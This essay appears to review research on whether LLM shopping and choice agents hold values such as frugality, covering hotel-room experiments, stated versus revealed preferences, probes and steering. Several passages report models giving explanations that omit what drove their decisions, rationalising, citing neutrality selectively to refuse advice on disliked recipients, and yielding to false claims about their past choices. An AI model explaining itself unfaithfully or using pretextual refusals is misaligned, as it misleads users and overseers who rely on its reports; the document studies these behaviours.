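Reusens and colleagues repeated their hotel-room choice tasks with two descriptions of the guest. One guest was a student who wanted to travel the world on as small a budget as possible. The other was a business traveler whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible.

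For the student, Gemini 3.1 Pro always took the cheapest room, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in more than 95% of the choices. An assistant that takes "as budget-friendly as possible" literally should always choose the cheapest room, so these results are less revealing than they seem. Few real students would give up free cancellation to save a few dollars, but the prompt described an extreme student.

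For the business traveller, Gemini's estimated valuation of access to the hotel club rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night. Price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices, as it should if the guest doesn't care about the company's money. The estimate divides by the weight on price and becomes enormous as that weight approaches zero, so the higher figure shouldn't be read as what Gemini would pay.

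The other features give a better idea of what changed. If the description had only reduced the weight on price, every valuation would have risen by the same factor. The table gives the factors, calculated from the published estimates. For people, it compares business travellers with all the guests in the earlier hotel study.

| Feature | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
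| Smartphone | 131 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 115 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Club access | 109 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Higher floor | 93 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Harbour view | 65 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Free cancellation | 26 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Free cancellation rose the least for Gemini and GPT-4o and the second least for Llama, which makes sense because a refund is worth less to a guest who isn't paying. The club, the drinks and the smartphone, which make a stay more comfortable, mostly rose more. Gemini's factors are imprecise because they all depend on a tiny price weight, but the pattern looks more like a new set of trade-offs than a single rule.

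However, the description both removes the guest's reason to save and asks for comfort. An agent that valued low cost for its own sake might have kept saving the company's money if the company hadn't asked for comfort. A proper devaluation test would keep the sentence about who pays and leave out the request for comfort.

Reusens and colleagues also combined the business description with three past stays in which the guest had chosen the more expensive room. Gemini then started to prefer higher prices. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that one rule replaced another. When a company pays for everything, the guest has a reason to ignore price but not to prefer a higher one. The model may have treated price as a sign of comfort, although the descriptions already listed the features that made a room comfortable.

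### The case for a guess about the user

The user-model explanation fits much of this evidence. An assistant can't directly observe what its user wants. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that it has to rely on substitutes such as the prompt, past behaviour and demographic details. When none of these indicates the user's preferences, its best guess is what would suit most people, and most people like low prices and good ratings. It should revise that guess when it learns something about the particular user.

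On this explanation, it's good that the defaults give way so easily. The default would not be one of the assistant's values, just as a waiter's habit of bringing tap water isn't a view about mineral water. An assistant that kept buying cheap rooms for a guest whose company had asked for comfort would be imposing its own priorities.

Past purchases provide the best support, because they give the agent information about the user without instructing it. All three models valued club access less when the guest had chosen the cheaper room on three past stays. When the guest had chosen the more expensive room on all three, their valuations rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Gemini's valuation changed much more after the business description, by a factor of 109, so its response apparently depended on the strength of the evidence. A price rule would not have responded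 to past stays, but a model could be copying the pattern in the examples without forming any view of the guest.

An agent that yields to its user may still have a value of its own, as may one that defers to a booking site, so we can't tell from its yielding where the default came from. The case where the employer pays is a better test, provided that neither the user nor the employer says what they want.

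The size of the changes is also a weak point. Business travellers valued club access at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411, a difference of about a quarter. A model that estimated guests' preferences well should have made only a modest adjustment for a business trip. The models may instead have learned crude rules about types of people, such as "students take the cheapest" and "executives take the best". These rules would still be guesses about the user, but they would work badly for a student whose back hurts after sleeping on a cheap bed.

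The experiments can't show that the models are incapable of modest adjustments, because none of the prompts warranted one. "On a tight budget" and "fully paying for everything" are strong statements, and a model that weighs considerations carefully and one that follows a crude rule would both respond strongly to them.

### Paying part of the bill

Information that should change the weight on price only slightly would separate the two readings. Partial reimbursement is a convenient example because we can calculate how large the change should be. Suppose the employer reimburses a share r of the price, and better sound is worth W dollars to the user. The user should be indifferent between the two pairs when

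W = (1 − r) × Δ, so Δ = W / (1 − r),

where Δ is the difference in price. If W is $20, the user would accept a price difference of up to $20 without reimbursement, about $22 with 10% reimbursement, $40 with 50% and $200 with 90%. Gemini's increase by a factor of 109 is what we'd expect if the employer reimbursed about 99%.

The next table shows how often three hypothetical agents would buy the $55 pair instead of the $25 pair. The first two value better sound at $20 and choose inconsistently when the options are close, as in the earlier example with headphones A and B. The third follows "take the cheapest" but switches to "take the best" when someone else pays any part of the bill.

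| Share reimbursed | Guesses what the user wants | Values low cost, whoever pays | Replaces one rule with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 12% | 100% |
| 50% | 73% | 12% | 100% |
| 90% | 97% | 12% | 100% |

The 10% row is the control that the existing experiments lack. A small reimbursement should barely move an agent that weighs the user's interests, but completely change the choice of one that swaps rules. A few runs would be enough to detect the swap, while reliably telling 20% from 12% would take more than 300 runs per condition. The row with no reimbursement should mention the employer too, for example by saying that the company doesn't cover headphones. Otherwise, the word "employer" alone might trigger the swap.

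Some evidence suggests that models can follow more detailed descriptions of what to care about. Abels and colleagues gave models 24 profiles with different priorities among their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and estimated the models' priorities from their choices in three games. The estimates broadly matched the profiles, but the exact weights varied between models and games. This broad match doesn't show whether a 10% change in the reason for a choice would change the model's behavior by about the right amount.

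The average rate of choosing the better pair can also mislead. An agent that swaps rules at random in a fifth of its runs would buy the $55 pair 20% of the time, as often as the agent that weighs the user's interests. Raising the price of the better pair to $325 would distinguish them. With 10% reimbursement, the agent that weighs the user's interests would almost never buy it, while the agent that swaps rules would still buy it in a fifth of its runs.

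## How much does the agent's own endorsement count?

An experimenter can ask an agent whether it values low cost. If the agent says it wants to keep spending down and stands by that aim, this seems to count in favour of its having that value, and some philosophers treat such endorsement as part of what a value is. But a language model can write a convincing endorsement of almost anything, so the answer is useful only if a model without the value would have answered differently.

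### Wanting and valuing

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug and both take it, though one wants to be free of the craving and the other is glad to have it. Only the second addict wants to act on the craving. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of their desires wins a "wanton".

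Gary Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire. We can ask whether the person endorses that desire too, and so on without end. Watson instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, which means judging it to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racket into the opponent's face but see nothing good in doing so.

On Frankfurt's account, an agent values low cost only if it wants that aim to guide its purchases. On Watson's, it must judge that saving money is worthwhile. An agent that always takes the lowest price and has no view about doing so would be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. On both accounts, an agent can also endorse a heuristic, as a busy person might approve of their habit of buying the cheapest milk.

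One objection is that people can have values they don't endorse. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Some philosophers conclude that Huck cares about Jim in a way his own principles condemn. Similarly, an agent that looked for hidden fees and suggested repairs would seem frugal even if it denied caring about money. People can also judge something good without really valuing it, as Watson later accepted.

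Another objection is that the same influence may produce both a desire and the endorsement of it. If a hypnotist makes someone crave a drug and also makes them glad of the craving, the gladness hardly makes the craving more their own. This objection applies especially to language models, because training may produce both the default and the endorsement.

### Trained to give acceptable reasons

Developers train language models on text in which people explain themselves, and usually reward answers that raters approve of. A model can therefore learn which reasons sound acceptable whether or not those reasons guide its choices. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models agreed almost perfectly on the values they stated, far more than people did, but often didn't act on those values. If almost every model endorses the same values, an endorsement can't explain why one model buys cheap headphones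 and another doesn't.

Suppose that 95% of agents that value low cost say so when asked, and that 90% of agents that merely follow "take the cheapest" say so too. An endorsement then multiplies the odds of a value by

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06,

which is almost nothing. These numbers are hypothetical, but denials would be more informative in this case, because they would be twice as common among the rule-followers.

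An endorsement learned in training can still be true. People also learn their values from others, along with ways of justifying them. But a developer could train a model to describe itself as thrifty without including any shopping in the training data. Whether the description fits the model's purchases would then depend on how far the training carried over to shopping.

### Naming tradition and filtering by stars

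Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared what agents wrote with what they did next. When the prompt described Sarah as valuing tradition, one DeepSeek agent wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, then searched the descriptions for signs of ownership. Other agents stated the same intention but filtered by star rating and took the first result. In another run, an agent wrote about the environment and then put a discounted product in the cart. The researchers call this mismatch a reasoning-action gap.

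The researchers sorted the agents' reasoning into three types. In interpretive reasoning, the agent connects a value to something on the page, such as tradition to family ownership. In procedural reasoning, it lists the steps or filters it will use. In rationalisation, it uses the language of the value but follows a generic cue, for example by clicking on a discount and citing universalism, a concern for all people and for nature, as the reason. Broad values mostly led to interpretive reasoning, and narrower preferences, such as vegan food, mostly led to procedural reasoning.

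An observer can't reliably recognise rationalisation from the text alone. To tell whether "Sarah values tradition, so I will look for a family-owned café" is interpretive reasoning or an empty phrase, the observer has to check whether the agent then looks for one. The classification is also somewhat uncertain because the three researchers who coded the data reviewed different parts of it, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

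An agent whose actions don't match its stated values may still have meant what it said. One agent wrote that high ratings or certain price ranges might indicate a traditional café. That is a poor guess, but an agent that made it could filter by stars while trying to favor traditional cafés. An agent may also have no way to filter by ownership. Before counting a mismatch against an agent, researchers should check that the page offers a reasonable way to act on the value.

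Runs where the action matched the value took about 1.8 more steps than runs where it didn't, so longer searches may be a sign that an agent is acting on its stated reasons. But the relationship is weak. The paper reports that it accounts for 13% of the variation in steps, but the paper's test statistic implies about 3%.

In these runs the prompt gave the agent a value, so the gap shows that an agent can name an aim and fail to pursue it even when told to care about it. This weakens the case that agents valued frugality in the runs where the prompt gave no value, because part of the evidence was that they called products affordable. An agent that took the first search result and then needed a reason could also have called the product affordable.

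### Reasons that the model leaves out

What an agent says may match what it does and still omit what decided its choice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such omissions in seven models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. A language model suggested factors that might matter, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. Software then produced two versions of each application, one that made the factor prominent and one that removed it. If changing the factor shifted decisions in a consistent direction, the researchers checked whether the screening model had cited it. They counted an influence as hidden if the model cited the factor in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

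Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one of these cases, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the other version. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

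The hidden influences on hiring were also small, about 3 to 5 points, far below the effect of ratings on most shopping agents. Models may mention large influences but omit small ones. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o record which features the shopping agents mentioned in their reasoning, and these broadly matched the features that affected the agents' choices. However, GPT-4o put many of the deciding factors under "other" and may have misread some of the reasoning.

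Models can also leave stronger influences out of their explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which reordering answer options biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers. The models often gave those answers and wrote detailed justifications, even for wrong ones, without mentioning the order. People do much the same. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None named position as a reason, and they cited differences in the stockings instead.

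Researchers could show shopping agents two versions of a page that differ only in a discount badge, then check whether the agents that change their choice mention the badge. This would test whether an agent reports the cue it used. But an agent that correctly writes "I chose this pair because it was cheaper" could value low cost, be following a price rule or be guessing what the user wants.

### When "it depends" is an option

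Stated preferences and choices can also disagree because the question forces the model to take a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority in general. To measure revealed preferences, the ones that choices imply, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values. They then ranked the values in both sets of answers.

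They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Options when stating preferences | Options in the dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one value | Must pick one action | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
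| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one action | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, and a correlation of 0.7 means they typically differ by between three and four. If the rankings were unrelated, the ranks would typically differ by six or seven places.

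The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. When a model could decline to take a side, its remaining statements presumably reflected its stronger preferences, and these predicted its choices better. Neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model, so much of what a forced question measures may be a weak lean that the model wouldn't state if it could stay neutral.

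The correlation between the models' stated values and their choices fell to near zero when they could also avoid taking a side in the dilemmas. Some models did so almost every time, which left too few decisive choices for a reliable ranking. The low correlation is therefore poor evidence that the models act against their stated values. It suggests that many of their choices reflected little commitment when they had to take a side.

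Default purchases are also usually forced choices. An agent told to buy headphones has to buy a pair, so even a slight lean towards low prices could decide the purchase every time. Researchers could measure the strength of the lean by adding an option such as "no preference, ask the user". If an agent buys the cheaper pair in 90% of forced choices but usually takes the neutral option when it's available, its default mostly breaks ties. Researchers should also vary the price difference, since an agent that values low cost could reasonably be neutral about saving 50 cents but not about saving $50.

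"Depends" doesn't always mean a weak preference, though. Whether privacy should take priority over truthfulness does depend on the case, and training may teach models to be cautious about moral dilemmas but not about headphones. The dilemmas were also hypothetical. Wang and colleagues raise this objection against *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which treats a model's answers about an imagined self-driving car as revealed preferences.

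### Preferences that predict advice but not effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences predict their behaviour in separate conversations. They asked five models which of two potential donation recipients they preferred, for every pair from a list of 72. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

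In new conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These results are good evidence that the preferences are stable, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" ask for the same judgement. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

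The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. Three of the models said they had to stay neutral in 27–30% of refusals involving the least-liked quarter of recipients, but in only 1–2% of those involving the most-liked quarter. A single refusal on grounds of neutrality would look principled, and only comparing many refusals shows that the models' use of this reason varied with their preferences.

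Preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the recipient, one showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on agentic web research and cybersecurity tasks, but they tested only ten recipients per model there and could have missed a small effect.

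A default purchase is more like advice than a reading test, because the agent has to favour one option over another. A stated preference for low cost might therefore predict which headphones an agent puts in the cart but not whether it searches five pages for a better deal. A value should affect both, at least when the agent knows that searching could save money. But the lack of an effect on effort is only weak evidence against a value, because models are trained to be helpful and so may try as hard as they can for every recipient.

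### Statements that could turn out to be wrong

An endorsement is more informative if the agent gives it before choosing and in a separate session. Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for each question because a model that has just stated a principle may adjust its next choice to match. If the agent is asked after choosing, it can invent a principle that fits its choice.

A separate session doesn't remove every effect of asking. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate their own states, such as happiness and interest, from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with readings of the models' internal activity. The ratings were only weakly related to readings from before the question, but tracked those from just after it more closely. A question about the length of the previous answer shifted the readings about as much as a question about the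 model's state. If this also applies to values, an agent's answer may partly describe a state that the question created.

The statement should also be specific, because "I care about value for money" fits nearly any purchase. If an agent instead says it would accept a rating ten points lower to save $15 but not $5, the experimenter can offer savings from $1 to $30 and see where it switches. The agent could also predict whether it would still buy the cheap pair if the user's employer paid, and the experimenter could check that prediction against its purchases.

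Models can sometimes make such precise reports. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models on example decisions that followed randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The weights never appeared in the training text, but the models could report them when asked how heavily they would weigh each attribute. Further training improved their reports, including those about weights the researchers had not instilled.

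But an agent can report a preference accurately without endorsing it, just as an addict can describe a craving and still hate it. The weights in *Self-Interpretability* were random, and the model's knowledge of them doesn't make them its values. An experimenter could get closer to Frankfurt's distinction by letting the agent write the shopping instructions for another agent. If it passes on the aim of keeping total costs down, and not just its habit of taking the lowest listed price, it is favouring the aim over the habit, though it might still be guessing what the user would want.

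Reasons for rejecting an option are also specific enough to test. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to answer questions by choosing among short profiles, then to name a profile they had ruled out and what it lacked. Llama 3.1 8B rejected a 1921 film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

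When three models chose among four options, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. But the difference was not statistically reliable with three other models, or when the original three chose among six options. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing.

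If an agent says that it rejected the $15 headphones because they can't be returned, a researcher could add free returns and ask again. *Position* (2026) proposes training models with similar checks, so that they learn to act in line with the reasons they give. This would make an agent's statements more useful for predicting its purchases, but agreement between its words and choices would be weaker evidence that it held a value before the training.

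### Showing the agent its own choices

Another test is to show the agent a purchase that contradicts what it said. Suppose it says it wants to keep total spending down, but it bought the $15 pair with a $30 delivery charge when a $25 pair shipped free. If it endorses the aim, it should call the purchase a mistake and avoid similar ones.

No published study seems to have done this with shopping defaults, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested something close by giving models false information about their choices. The method comes from research on "choice blindness" in people, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what someone chose for an alternative and asks them to justify choosing the alternative. In Wu's version with people, 50 participants picked the better of two AI responses and were sometimes asked to explain why they had picked the other one. They failed to notice 91% of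 the 200 swaps.

Fifteen language models first chose between two responses and gave their reasons. The experimenter then calmly told them they had preferred the other response. Nine models almost always corrected this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 criticised a response as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as clear and focused after being told that this was its choice. Models were more likely to accept the false choice when their original preference was weak.

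A model that corrects an experimenter who misstates its choice may be rereading the conversation rather than showing commitment. When the models' first answers gave no reasons for their choices, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false choices rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected nearly all of them. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pushed the model to change its mind, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A model that yields to pressure may only be agreeing with the user, so a test of endorsement should present the record neutrally.

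The opposite tendency can also mislead. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. An agent might therefore defend an expensive purchase because it sees in the record that it made it, even if it would criticise another agent for the same purchase.

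Researchers can also show a model the values behind each option without pushing it either way. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) asked models to choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, then repeated the question with the values behind each action spelled out. Larger models and models with more alignment training generally kept their choices more often. Keeping a choice after learning which values it reflects is some evidence of endorsement, but the models may have reached the same answer twice without paying attention to the values.

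Telling a model to follow its own stated ranking of values doesn't reliably make its choices match that ranking. Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own rankings of the 16 values and told them to follow the rankings strictly in the dilemmas. The match improved for a few models, but it often got worse, including for all the Claude models. This may be because a list of 16 values is hard to apply when several of them support each action. A single aim, such as low total cost, would be a fairer test.

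For a shopping agent, what it says after seeing the record matters less than how it shops next.

| What the agent says about the costly purchase | What it does in later tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It was a mistake | Checks total costs | The agent endorses the aim, or has learned to check delivery charges |
| It was a mistake | Keeps taking the lowest listed price | The endorsement doesn't guide its purchases |
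| It was right, for a new reason | Follows that reason consistently | It has a different aim from the one it stated |
| It was right, for a new reason | Keeps taking the lowest listed price | Rationalisation |
| It doesn't care about total cost after all | Shops as before | The first endorsement was empty, or the agent is yielding to the record |

The later tasks need to include the record, because without it the agent would start from the same point as before. But the agent can also learn from the record that a low listed price can hide a large delivery charge. To separate this learning from self-correction, researchers could show some copies of the agent the same record, presented as another agent's purchase. If those copies improve just as much, the agent didn't need to see the mistake as its own. It may still care about total cost, since an agent with no interest in saving money would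 have little reason to use the information. A change that goes beyond the record would be more revealing, for example if an agent that had seen only the delivery charge began to check baggage fees when booking flights.

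## Can measurements inside the model decide the matter?

What an agent writes about its purchases is still behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what a chooser wants. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also examine what happens between reading the page and buying the headphones. They can train a probe to read a quantity from that activity, and they can use steering, which means altering the activity, to see whether the choice changes.

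### How probes and steering work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activation. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the list has 5,376 entries. A linear probe turns the list x into a single score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

To train the probe, researchers give the model thousands of texts for which they already know the quantity they want to measure, such as how strongly the model prefers a task. They then find the weights w and the constant b that bring the scores closest to the known values. A probe with more weights than training texts can fit almost any set of values, so the researchers limit the size of the weights and test the probe on new texts.

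The probe's weights also define a direction, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activation. For example, if the activation is (3, 1) and the probe has weights (0.5, −0.2) and no constant, the score is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Adding twice the weights changes the activation to (4, 0.6) and the score to 1.88. Adding a positive multiple of the weights always raises the score, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then chooses differently.

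Researchers can also find a direction without a probe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 now and $100 in a week. The researcher fills in the impatient answer in one copy of the question and the patient answer in another, then subtracts one activation from the other. The average difference over many such questions gives a direction for impatience.

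### Three marks of an evaluative representation

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call an evaluative representation, which captures how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as good, for example, is evaluative rather than merely descriptive, as representing it as cold would be. They propose three marks of such a representation: a probe for it predicts the model's choices across tasks and contexts, the probe's reading changes when the model's evaluation changes, and steering along the representation changes what the model chooses.

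Researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included real ChatGPT requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From these choices the researchers fitted a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues did for outcomes. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each prompt.

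| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the probe's scores and the utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same correlation for topics left out of the training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Times the probe singled out the right task among 50 after a one-sentence change to a persona | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Difference in how often the model chose a task when steered towards it and away from it | 94 points | 6 points |

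The predictions were good on both models, and better than those of a probe trained on a separate program that encodes only what a text is about. The models' own activity therefore contained information about their preferences beyond the topic of the task.

To change the models' evaluations, the researchers changed the persona in the prompt. In the test with 50 tasks, they varied one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, so that the persona was, for example, either fascinated or bored by talks on AI. In another test, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower under the default persona but 1.15 points higher under an evil one. The text-encoding program's probe scored them lower under both personas. On Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

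To steer the models, the researchers added the direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. Going from a strong push against a task to a strong push for it raised Gemma's rate of choosing it from about 1% to 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. But in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering barely worked on Qwen, even with pushes up to 40 times as strong. Other steering methods may suit Qwen's architecture better. For now, the evidence that the direction controls choices comes from Gemma.

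Even in Gemma, ordinary choices don't seem to depend on the direction. When the researchers removed it from the model's activity, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more of them. Steering therefore shows only that the direction can override a choice. Williams (2026), in the philosophical review *Do bots feel bad?*, calls the steering result the strongest evidence to date of a shared scale of value that drives a language model's choices, but adds that the researchers have found at most part of the mechanism, because removing the direction did so little.

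### The same direction in different personas

Gilg and colleagues also applied the direction from the default assistant to six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and the evil persona. Steering worked on all of them, moving the average rate of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%. The probe's predictions carried over less well. Its scores correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. This is better than the −0.15 expected if the probe had only tracked the assistant's preferences, but it explains only about 6% of the variation. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe could barely predict the sadist's preferences.

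These results count against treating the direction as a value. Helpful tasks score higher on it under one persona and cruel tasks score higher under another, so it resembles a signal for "pick this" more than a standing aim. It also separates true statements from false ones, and steering Gemma along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. An agent that follows "take the cheapest" presumably has an internal signal marking the cheapest pair as the one to pick. A probe trained on its purchases could find that signal, and steering along it could change what the agent buys, even though the agent had no aim of saving money.

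### Did the agent see the facts?

Probes may be more useful for the narrower question of whether an agent that chose badly had misread the situation. Arghal and colleagues tried this with the model that moved through a grid to a goal square. They rotated and reflected the grid, swapped the start with the goal, and exchanged rows with columns. These changes preserve the length of the shortest path and the density of walls, and they made no significant difference. When two routes were equally short and one contained the useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

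The researchers then trained probes on activity from just before and just after the model's written reasoning.

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square of the grid contained | 75% | 60% |
| The model's next move | 42% | 66% |

Before reasoning, the model's internal activity held a map that showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but few details of the walls. After reasoning, the map was harder to read from the activity, but the next move was easier to read. Activity from before the reasoning predicted plans of five or more moves better, though the probe got all five moves right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Researchers should therefore probably measure a shopping agent's activity before it reasons to learn what it noticed, and afterwards to predict its next click.

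The decoded maps could explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, as if the model had moved sensibly towards a slightly wrong goal location. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the probe missed some of the information the model was using.

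Researchers could use a probe for total cost in the same way on an agent that bought the $15 headphones and paid $30 for delivery. If the agent's internal activity did not reflect the delivery charge, the purchase would be weak evidence about its values.

Even if the charge had left a trace inside the model, the agent might not have used it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three small or older models in WebShop, a simulated shop that scores each purchase by how well it matches the user's instructions. They trained a probe to predict which of two products would lead to the higher score if clicked. In 40–44% of the decisions they analysed, the probe identified the better product while the agent preferred the worse one. The reverse happened in only 8–13%.

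Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Steering along a direction fitted to how the activity itself changes as the expected score rises worked better, raising the average score of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.36 to 0.45. So the best direction for reading a quantity may not be the best one for changing a choice, and a failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that the quantity plays no role. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues found that replacing activity in one layer at the points where their probes had worked did nothing, and they could change the model's moves only by intervening in all layers at once.

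### Salt and pepper

English speakers say "salt and pepper" far more often than "pepper and salt". A language model picks up such habits from its training text, but nobody would say that it values putting the salt first. Word order is therefore a good control case. If researchers can read and steer a habit of phrasing inside the model, then being able to read and steer a default doesn't show that the default is a value.

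In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 75 such pairs in eight languages and counted how often each order appears in large collections of web text. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B's activations to predict how strongly usage favors one order. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the real figures. A probe that used only about 12 of the activation's 2,560 entries reached 0.52.

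Steering also changed the model's word order, mostly by weakening whichever order it already favoured. The same steering made "men and women" less likely in languages where the model had strongly favoured it, and more likely in Turkish, where the model had favoured "women and men". Word order hardly changed in Japanese and Chinese, because one order already had nearly all the probability.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the strength of these preferences and that the encoding affects its output. The evidence for an effect is weaker than in the study of task choices. They report no comparison with random directions, so any large enough disturbance might have weakened the preferences. If steering controlled their strength, positive steering should also strengthen them and negative steering should weaken them. But strong positive steering flattened the preferences across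 the whole set of pairs, and negative steering weakened them in the "men and women" example.

The control case is therefore only a partial match. A habit of phrasing can leave a detectable trace in the model's activity, and interfering with that trace changes the habit, but nobody has yet steered word order as precisely as Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices. The comparison doesn't undermine their finding that a direction can control choices. But being able to predict a default from the model's activity and push it up or down doesn't show that the default is a value.

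Changes in evaluation are a harder test for a habit to pass, but they aren't decisive. A prompt that says "you adore cheese" changes both the model's choices and the probe's readings, whether the model has an aim or a list of rules. The test with the expiring voucher would be more informative. If the probe's score for the cheap pair fell when buying it saved nobody any money, the agent's evaluation would depend on more than the price tag. The score could fall even if the agent still bought the cheap pair, just as the models in WebShop did not always choose the products that their own activity marked as better.

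### One direction for cheap picks, or one for each cue?

Suppose a model picks cheap headphones, hotels and flights. A single direction in its activations might account for all these picks, or the model might have separate directions for low prices, discount badges and words such as "budget". Gemma-3-27B would be a good model to test, because researchers have already steered its choices and *PriceBench* places it among the eight most price-sensitive models.

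The researchers would train a probe on pages listing headphones to read how much money each pair would save the user. They would then apply it, without retraining, to other kinds of choice.

| Test of the direction found with headphones | One direction for saving | A separate direction for each cue |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices between hotels | Succeeds | May succeed, since hotels have prices too |
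| Compare a $15 pair plus $30 delivery with a $25 pair that ships free | The $25 pair scores higher | The $15 pair scores higher |
| Predict whether the agent repairs or replaces a broken pair, with no prices shown | Succeeds | Fails |
| Steer the agent while it decides about the repair | Repairs become more or less common | Little or no effect |

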